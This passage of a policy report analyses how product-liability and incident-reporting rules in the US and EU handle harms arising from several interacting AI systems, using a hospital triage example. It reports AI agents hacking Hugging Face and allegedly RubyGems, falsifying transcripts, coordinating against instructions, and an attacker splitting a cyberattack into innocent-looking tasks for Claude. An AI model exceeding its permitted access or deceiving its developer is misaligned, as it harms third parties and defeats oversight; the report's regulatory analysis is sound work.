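Customers could not connect to DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted into the next afternoon. Testing one Enactor at a time would not have revealed the design flaw. If either the delay or the clean-up had not happened, the address would not have been emptied, so each passes the "but for" test and choosing one as the decisive step would be arbitrary. Amazon did not have to choose, and switched off both programs worldwide until it could correct how they worked together.

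Amazon's engineers identified the faulty address records within 50 minutes, and the company could later reconstruct the order of events from its own logs. If the two Enactors had belonged to different companies, one company would have logged a successful update and the other the routine deletion of an outdated plan, with no obvious error in either log.

### Joining logs from several companies

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to interact increasingly with those of partners, customers and suppliers. They warn that failures can then arise from interactions outside any single organisation's controls. Investigators of such a failure have to combine logs that each company designed for its own use.

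The logs need shared identifiers. If A's log lists patient 8841 and B's log lists bed request 17, an investigator can't tell that the two entries concern the same person. Passing one identifier between systems with each case solves this, if every company records it.

The agents' clocks also have to agree. Suppose A's log shows a correction to a patient's rank at 10:00:05, and B's log shows that it moved the patient at 10:00:03. B seems to have acted before the correction arrived. But if A's clock was four seconds fast, A sent the correction at 10:00:01, and investigators would need to find out why B ignored it. In Du and Chen's system, each message lists the earlier messages that led to it, which gives investigators a second way to establish the order. Each message also carries its author's digital signature, so companies can't later dispute who sent it, and deletions from the shared record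 leave a visible gap.

Investigators also need the exact version and settings of each system, because AI products change. To rerun the systems, they need everything else that affected the result, which in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment included the position in a sequence of random numbers.

Each company should keep the messages its system received as well as those it sent. The drop from 30% to 17% in the study by Chen and colleagues roughly measures what investigators lose without the inputs and the description of the system. Keeping both sets of messages also lets investigators check one company's record against the other's. American regulators could not always do this with brokers' orders before the Consolidated Audit Trail.

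Even a complete record of messages can omit an interaction. Du and Chen acknowledge that their method can't detect influence that passes outside the recorded channel. The German petrol stations sent each other no messages and reacted only to public prices. In the hospital, A and B might affect each other only through a crowded ward. The logs therefore have to include what each system observed about its surroundings, and the deployer may be the only one with a record of those surroundings.

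With all of this, an investigator could rerun the recorded cases and measure the four rates, but only if both companies' software is in one place. Competitors are unlikely to give each other their software, so a regulator or an independent laboratory would probably have to host the test.

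## Existing rules for harms that involve several companies' products

Companies rarely share their safety records with each other unless a law requires it. In the US, the maker of a medicine and the maker of its injector must sometimes share injury reports with each other within five days. Companies that make or run automated vehicles must report crashes to a US regulator before the cause is known. An EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several companies liable for the same harm.

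### A medicine and its injector

In US law, a combination product includes at least two of these three kinds of product: medicines, medical devices, and biological products such as vaccines. An injector sold already filled with medicine is one example, and a single company usually holds its approval. The parts can also come in separate packages, each labelled for use with the other, and different companies may then hold the approvals. The FDA calls these companies "constituent part applicants" in its 2016 final rule, published in the Federal Register.

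Suppose one company sells a medicine for severe allergic reactions and another sells the injector. A patient uses both and still ends up in hospital. The doctor complains to the medicine's maker, whose chemists find nothing wrong with the batch. The injector's maker could check whether the device released the full dose, but may never hear about the patient.

The rule in eCFR's *What information must you share with other constituent part applicants* closes this gap by requiring a company that learns of a death, serious injury or other adverse experience associated with the combination to inform the other company within five calendar days. The company doesn't have to work out first which part was responsible. It must also keep a copy of what it sent, the dates it received the information and passed it on, and the recipient's name and address.

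Each company also reports to the FDA, but only about its own part. Under eCFR's *What reports must you submit to FDA for your combination product*, the medicine's maker follows the rules for medicines and the injector's maker follows those for devices. A company that holds the approval for the whole combination must follow both. For example, it must report device malfunctions even if the FDA approved the combination as a medicine. Reports of serious, unexpected reactions to the medicine are due within 15 days, or 30 if the FDA approved the combination as a device. One report is enough if it satisfies both sets of rules.

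Even for approved combinations, the duty to share leaves out near misses. A malfunction that hurt nobody is probably not an adverse experience, so the injector's maker could report it to the FDA without telling its partner. The companies also have no duty to investigate together.

The rule's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It does not cover ceftriaxone and lansoprazole, because both are medicines and the FDA approved them separately. It also places no duties on hospitals, because the scope provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits the rule to companies that hold the approvals.

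The rule would not have helped in the hospital example, because triage software A and bed software B are two products of the same kind and nobody approved them as a pair. If a similar rule did cover them, the hospital might complain to Company A about 20 delayed patients and to Company B about 30, with 5 patients reported to both. After exchanging reports, each company would know of 45 cases, which would be a good reason to investigate. But neither would learn how often delays occur in hospitals that use only one of the products.

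The FDA defended the rule as a way to keep products safe and effective once they are on the market. A practical argument for its narrow scope is that companies whose products carry joint labelling know who their partner is. Under a broader rule, the maker of lansoprazole would have to write to the makers of thousands of medicines that its patients might also take.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

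The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required reports of automated vehicle crashes since 2021. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. In 2026 NHTSA asked to extend the data collection under this version.

The duty applies to companies that NHTSA has named on a list, not to private owners. The list includes vehicle makers, suppliers of automated driving equipment or software, and operators of automated fleets. A carmaker, its software supplier and a taxi company can therefore all have the duty for the same car.

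The deadline depends on the system and the damage. "Driver assistance" here means a system that steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

| System in use within 30 seconds before the crash | Result of the crash | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving or driver assistance | A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 5 days after the company has notice |
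| Automated driving | A vehicle towed away | 5 days after the company has notice |
| Automated driving | Other damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the following month |

A vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed or somebody alleges that it did. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag it cannot identify, and an automated van behind it swerves to avoid a collision and hits a cyclist. Each vehicle's behaviour may be acceptable, but once somebody alleges that the taxi contributed, both operators must report the crash.

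The duty to report doesn't depend on either operator finding a defect or agreeing that its vehicle contributed. A news article or a lawsuit counts as notice, whether or not the company has verified it. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate for possible defects. If companies had to report only after a defect was proven, the reports would come too late for that, and each company would decide when it had proof against itself. Before the order, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, timely notice of crashes was limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. Companies that fail to report now risk a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

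Until 2025, every company with a reporting duty for a crash had to report it separately. Now, if several companies are responsible for the same vehicle or its equipment, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company must still make sure that one of them has reported the crash.

NHTSA encourages a company reporting a crash to cite the number of any existing report it knows of on that crash. The agency also gives reports on the same crash a shared identifier, though the identifier can be wrong or missing if a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number. Drug safety analysts have no such link when two companies report the same patient.

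The order's text allows a single report when several companies are responsible for one vehicle. NHTSA's website describes the allowance more broadly, as covering any crash that involves more than one reporting company. A single report on the taxi and the van would be a poor record, because each operator has only its own vehicle's data. Those data should count as materially different information, but an operator can't be sure until it knows what the other has reported.

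Marsh (2026), the head of Robo Shepherd, objected in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that the broad definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers can't influence. This is a good reason not to count every report against the manufacturer, but it only weakly supports ending the collection of reports, because when vehicles interact, investigators often need them to find out whether a manufacturer's vehicle influenced the event.

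The data have other weaknesses, which NHTSA acknowledges. A company whose cars transmit detailed records will report more crashes than one that depends on customers to call. First reports may be incomplete, though companies must update reports of serious crashes when they receive important new information. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their software version confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to find a dangerous combination of versions. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far the vehicles travel.

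Leaving out patient numbers in the hospital example would cause the same problem as the missing distances. Under a similar order, A and B would have to report every dangerous delay they heard about while their software was running, without blaming anyone. If three groups of hospitals each treated 10,000 patients, the regulator would receive up to 120 reports from the group with both products, 30 from the group with A alone and 50 from the group with B alone. It couldn't calculate the interaction contrast, because it would receive no reports from hospitals with neither product and the reports it did receive wouldn't include patient numbers. If the group with both products had treated 40,000 patients instead, 120 delays would be only 3 per 1,000, the same rate as with A alone.

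### Compensation under the EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. Unlike the EU AI Act, it creates no duty to report incidents. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

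Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That brings the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

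Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial software update can count as a new product. (The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December". A correction changed this to "after 8 December", which closed a one-day gap between the old and new rules.)

**Products used together.** Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the "reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that customers are likely to use with it. The directive's introduction gives a smart home system as an example. A manufacturer therefore can't rely only on testing its product alone if it should have expected customers to use it with others.

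In the hospital example, if bed software is common, Company A should have foreseen that such software might move doubtful patients away from the nurses who recheck them. Company B should have foreseen that a low rank might be provisional. A court could find both products defective, even though each met the regulator's limit when tested alone. If the combination was too unusual to foresee, the court might find neither defective, and the patient would get no compensation under the directive.

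A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it connected to its product or allowed another company to connect. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, doesn't count as permission. Company A might therefore prefer to leave linking the two programs to the hospital, although a joint project would make the companies more likely to notice the problem.

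**Joint liability.** When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them. Suppose a delay causes €100,000 of damage and a court finds both products defective. The patient can collect the full amount from Company A, which must then try to recover a share from Company B under national law. The directive has no formula for dividing the amount between them. The Shapley shares of 4 and 6 would have A pay €40,000 and B pay €60,000, but a court might instead consider which company could have prevented the harm more easily. If B is bankrupt, A bears the whole cost. This is harsh on A, but otherwise the patient, who chose neither product, would bear the loss.

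The hospital's failure to schedule nurses' rounds in the distant ward wouldn't reduce the patient's claim against A or B. Small software companies have some protection, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to recover the compensation it pays from them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

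**Evidence.** A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

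These rules don't cover disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only Company A can't use them to get logs from Company B or the hospital. Joint liability lets the patient collect from one company, but the patient may have to sue both to prove how their products interacted.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the harm. On the simplest reading of the hospital figures, 6 of the 12 delays per 1,000 patients occur only because the hospital uses both products. If A's defect is that it becomes dangerous when used with B, correcting it would prevent those 6, so the chance that it caused a particular patient's delay is 50%. National courts would have to decide whether that is "likely". Logs of whether A ranked the patient low and B then chose the distant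 ward could settle what caused the delay.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose systems AI agents had broken into couldn't. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for work, and loss of private data. Purely financial losses aren't covered, so drivers who overpay for petrol couldn't claim.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The company's own ignorance is no excuse, so Company A couldn't defend itself by saying it had never tested its software with B's if doing so was feasible. This rule gives companies a reason to test combinations, whereas competition law can discourage them from studying how their software affects rivals' prices. Finland's draft doesn't allow this defence, according to Freeman and colleagues.

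Business groups object mainly to the presumptions in favour of injured people. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Business leaders and lawyers at a roundtable in March 2026 warned that differing national laws would lead to more litigation. Reed Smith gives the example of Finland and Sweden, whose proposed wording is less demanding than "excessive difficulties" and could make the presumptions easier to use.

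The directive's justification for the presumptions is that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do and can contest every presumption. This is convincing when a single product causes the harm, but less so when the harm arises from an interaction between products. Company A may know little about Company B's software, and the directive gives A access to the patient's evidence but not to B's.

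Lawsuits are also a slow way to detect a pattern of harm. A patient has to suspect the software before suing, and the Commission's planned public database will include only final judgments from higher courts. If Companies A and B settle every claim, other hospitals that use both products may never learn about the problem.

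## What AI incident laws require in the EU and three US states

AI incident laws are meant to reveal patterns of harm faster than lawsuits, which can take years, by requiring companies to notify an authority within days. The EU's AI Act contains two such requirements, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most powerful models. California has had a reporting law for developers of advanced models since January 2026, and similar laws will take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027.

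| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
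| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

### The EU's definition and deadlines

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI ..." that causes one of these results, whether directly or indirectly:

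- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires such incidents to be reported, but only for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device.

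The provider must notify the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It falls to ten days if somebody has died, and a suspected causal link is then enough to require a report. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

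These deadlines leave room for delay because an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider that hears of a patient's death but has no reason to connect it with its software can argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. If one system is faulty, an engineer will probably find the link soon. But if two systems cause the harm together and each works as approved, the provider may examine its own product, find nothing wrong and conclude that it has nothing to report. Operators of automated vehicles in the US, by contrast, must report a crash even if the cause is still unknown.

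Deployers have a smaller duty under Article 26. A deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duty to report. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

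Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. Recital 155, part of the Act's introduction, adds other devices and software. But a provider can analyse only the data it has, and Article 72 doesn't oblige the maker of the other system to supply any. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

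### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked the law for that purpose. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

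The postponement affects incident reports indirectly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date apparently didn't move. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. The most natural reading is that Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 but will bind almost nobody until December 2027. The timing is clearer for deployers, because Article 26 is in Chapter III and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists it under the later dates.

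Many existing products may stay outside the rules for longer. In an FAQ written before the omnibus, the European Commission said that the rules cover high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if somebody significantly modifies those systems. If the same principle applies to the new dates, a hospital that installs triage software in 2026 and never significantly modifies it could use it for years without any duty under Article 73.

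The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 26 September 2025. It accepted comments until 7 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft has gaps, including the example meant to show how the rules apply to medical devices.

### Do the EU rules assume a single faulty system?

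Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that the draft assumes one system causes each incident, in a single event. Their examples include the German petrol prices and the flash crash. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise when several AI systems interact. Two of the three writers work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which backed the survey of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues.

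The draft's four examples of indirect causation support them. In each, an AI system makes a mistake and then a doctor (in two of the examples), a lender or an employer acts on it. None of the examples involves a second AI system acting on the first one's output.

The draft's causation test is broader than its examples. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In the hospital example, this "but for" test counts both triage software A and bed software B as causes, because removing either would prevent some of the dangerous delays. Fernández Ashman and colleagues are therefore right about the drafters' assumptions but overstate how much the test depends on a single cause.

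A bigger obstacle is that something must have gone wrong with "an AI system". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as documented. If systems A and B both do what their providers promised, there may be no incident for a causation test to apply to. However, the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and a sympathetic authority could read this as including what two systems do together. The critics propose saying so explicitly, which would easily remove the doubt.

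The draft also gives providers a way to avoid reporting, because it excludes incidents due to wrong or unexpected use, or to unexpected errors by users. Company A could argue that it always relied on nurses to recheck doubtful cases, so the hospital erred by letting patients wait where nobody rechecked them.

Better guidance would not have made the critics' main examples reportable. Drivers who overpay for petrol lose money, but the draft defines harm to property as damage that stops people from using it as intended, and pricing software isn't on the high-risk list. The flash crash was serious but not irreversible, since most prices recovered within minutes. In the third example, a state-linked attacker split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. This was deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model, and the draft leaves such models to Article 55. Only an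 amendment to the Act could bring most of these cases under Article 73.

Under the draft, a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident, so the rule on such infringements does not provide a separate way to report harms from interacting systems. One version of the definition covers similar breaches in at least three member states, but only if "the same operator" commits them. That version excludes a harm produced by two companies' systems, however many countries it reaches.

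For some services, other EU laws suit interaction harms better. Where providers already have an equivalent duty to report, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. For AI that helps run power or water networks, the draft refers to the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. NIS2 requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Severe disruption to the service triggers this duty, whichever of their systems was responsible. An operator would therefore have to report a major blackout caused by two AI systems reacting to each other, even if neither had malfunctioned.

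### The duty on the most powerful models

The other EU duty covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful models. Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Article 55 sets no number of days, and the definition in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems rather than models. A code of practice fills in the details. Companies may sign it to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Its deadlines begin when a company learns that its model was involved:

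- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

One advantage of the code for interaction harms is that "involved" is a lower bar than "malfunctioned". A company could learn that its model took part in an attack long before it knew how much the model had contributed. The Commission has also published a form for these reports, and Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier for a company to report an event when its share of the responsibility is still unclear.

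### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

OpenAI reported its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes the objection that the Act exempts research. The Act doesn't apply to testing a model before it reaches the market, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The objection is weaker for the other agents, which ran on a model that OpenAI also sells. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and nobody planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face.

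It is also unclear which of the harms in Article 3(49) occurred. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's service kept running. The agents obtained limited private data, which might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the draft guidance on Article 73 would count only significant, large-scale interference with those rights. The code of practice provides a firmer basis for reporting, because an attack on another company fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

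*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The first conclusion seems right, given the code and the purpose of the reporting duty. The exemption lets companies experiment freely before release, and it makes little sense to extend it to an experiment that led to an intrusion into someone else's computers. But a court might follow the exemption's wording, and a company that hadn't signed the code would have a stronger case for not reporting.

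Other incidents went unreported. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

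OpenAI also sent no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. The law allows that reading, since a forum causes none of the listed harms. But Article 55 requires reports only after serious harm, so it does not cover near misses like this one, which would help an authority anticipate harm from groups of agents.

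### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

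In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

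*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the AI Office asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. That the AI Office had to ask for the number suggests that the reports under Article 55 had not given it a full picture.

These requests are an important addition to the reporting duty because an authority can ask about events that a company decided not to report. But the AI Office has to suspect something first. It knew whom to ask about RubyGems because outside researchers had identified OpenAI's agents. If the products of two little-known companies interacted, it might not know whom to ask or what to ask about. The Future Society and other campaign groups have also pointed out, in an open letter that Uuk describes, that the most demanding duties depend on what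 companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues complained in January that the draft guidance offered no route for outsiders to report incidents. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool and a tool for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain to the AI Office if the model's provider breaches its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. This helps if the company suspects the model's provider, but a company that suspects a harmful interaction with another firm's product has no comparable channel if nobody has broken a rule.

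### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

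1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

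A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Harm caused by two ordinary AI systems interacting will almost never meet these conditions. Neither company is likely to have trained a frontier model, so neither is likely to have a duty to report. Even if both products run on a frontier model, the harm must fit one of the four categories, which concern stolen weights, catastrophe, loss of control or deception. Harm from two programs that work as their makers intended fits none of them. Many interaction harms also consist of small losses to many people, which would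 be hard to describe as a single incident even if they exceeded $1 billion in total.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how high the reporting threshold is even for frontier models. It caused no reported death or injury and no damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth could arguably apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, and agents falsified parts of their transcripts and communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Someone would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether their behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

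New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start in 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The shorter deadline is useful when a developer recognises an emergency, but it makes no difference to a harm that no developer has to report or that nobody has connected with a model.

No US federal law imposes a general duty to report AI incidents, but some fields have their own duties, such as reporting crashes of automated vehicles. Manufacturers and hospitals must also report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. This wording is well suited to harms that arise when systems interact, because the reporter doesn't have to establish that the device was faulty or the only cause.

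### The hospital example under EU and Californian rules

Suppose it is 2028, the EU's high-risk rules apply, and both products are new enough to be covered. Company A's triage software is high-risk if it ranks emergency patients, because the Act's list includes that use. Bed allocation isn't on the list, so Company B's software is probably among the systems for which the Act creates no obligations. The European Commission says that when it prepared the original proposal, these were expected to make up 85% of AI systems.

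The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it harder to bring software like B's under the rules by another route, as a safety component of a regulated product. According to its introduction, AI intended solely for purposes such as "service efficiency" or automation is not a safety component. This sensibly avoids regulating harmless software, but it depends on the provider's intended purpose, and an interaction harm can come from a system that nobody thought was dangerous.

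Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after system A ranked him low and system B moved him to a distant ward. If the staff attribute his death only to a busy night, nobody has identified a serious incident and no deadline begins. If a hospital review finds on 20 March that the low rank contributed to his death, the hospital must tell Company A by 21 March. Company A must then report the death within ten days of hearing about it, which means by 31 March at the latest.

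The report would probably describe a misclassification by A, since the draft guidance gives a nearly identical example, in which a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor misses an illness as a result. The report would meet the law's deadline, but it might not mention B at all, which would leave half of the interaction out of the attribution.

Company A might also conclude from its own data that it has nothing to report. When A was the only product in use, there were 3 dangerous delays per 1,000 patients, 2 of which would have happened without it. A was responsible for one delay in three, so an engineer could reasonably call a link to any particular delay unlikely. In the hospital with both products, removing A would prevent 7 of the 12 delays, so the chance that a given delay depended on A is 58%, and for B it is 75%. Both figures meet a more-likely-than-not test, but only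 someone who knows all four rates can calculate them.

Company A's software is likely to be a medical device too, because it guides treatment. If so, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would come under the EU's medical device rules instead. Their definition of an incident, which the draft guidance quotes, includes "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". That wording could fit this case better than the AI Act's, because Company A may have failed to warn hospitals that its low ranks are provisional.

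After reporting under Article 73, Company A must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Company B has no such duty and might install a routine update the next day, which would make the interaction hard to reproduce.

| Party | What it knows | Duty under the EU AI Act | Duty under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
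| Company A (triage) | Its own rankings, and any complaints | Must report if it finds a likely link to serious harm, or suspects one after a death; narrower if the software is a medical device | None |
| Company B (beds) | Its own bed decisions, and any complaints | Probably none | None |
| Hospital | Both products' decisions and what happened to patients | Must tell Company A and the authorities once it has identified a serious incident | None |
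| Provider of a model on which A or B runs | Perhaps the requests sent to its model | Must report only if the model is among the most powerful and was involved in a serious incident | None, unless one of the four categories applies |

Company B may lawfully report nothing in either place, even if its engineers have noticed the problem. In California, SB 53 doesn't require anyone in the table to report, although federal rules on medical devices might require a report about A. In the EU, only the hospital could see the whole interaction, but its duty to report begins only when it has identified a serious incident. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor each high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention bed software, the hospital can follow them without ever comparing the system with the bed software.

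### The OECD's wider definition

The OECD's definition of an AI incident would cover the hospital's delays much more easily. It includes "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems". The Commission's draft guidance quotes this definition in a footnote.

| | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|
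| Number of systems | "An AI system" | "One or more AI systems" |
| What must have happened | An incident or malfunction | Development, use or malfunction |
| Number of events | "An incident" | One event, a circumstance or a series of events |
| Harm to health | Death or serious harm | Any injury or harm, with a separate category for serious incidents |

The word "use" in the OECD's definition matters at least as much as the plural "systems", because nobody has to show that A or B malfunctioned, only that the hospital's use of them led to harm. The words "series of events" also allow a single report on 12 delays that each look unremarkable. The OECD puts events that could have caused harm but didn't in a separate category, "AI hazards".

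Under a definition this wide, a busy hospital with several AI products could link one of them to almost any bad outcome, and an authority that received all those reports might overlook the important ones. In its draft, the Commission defends its own narrow reading of fundamental-rights breaches on the same grounds, as a way to filter out reports that require no action. The OECD avoids the problem largely because its definition obliges nobody to report. The Commission wants to align its system with the OECD's "wherever possible", but guidance can only interpret the AI Act. The guidance could state that an incident may arise from several systems together, but dropping the requirement that something went wrong would take another amendment.

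## Proposed incident reports for AI agents

Even if a law required the hospital to report its dangerous delays, an authority could connect the delays to triage software A and bed software B only if the report named both. Few report formats call for that. Of the three formats Sidhu and colleagues compared, only the OECD's covers whether several systems interacted. The European Commission's form concentrates on identifying one product, by database number, serial number and software version. A format from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds technical documentation.

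### What three newer proposals would record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to the organisation behind it. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors come from the developer, such as training data, standing instructions, or the code that connects a model to its tools.
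- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes by the agent, such as overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a choice badly.

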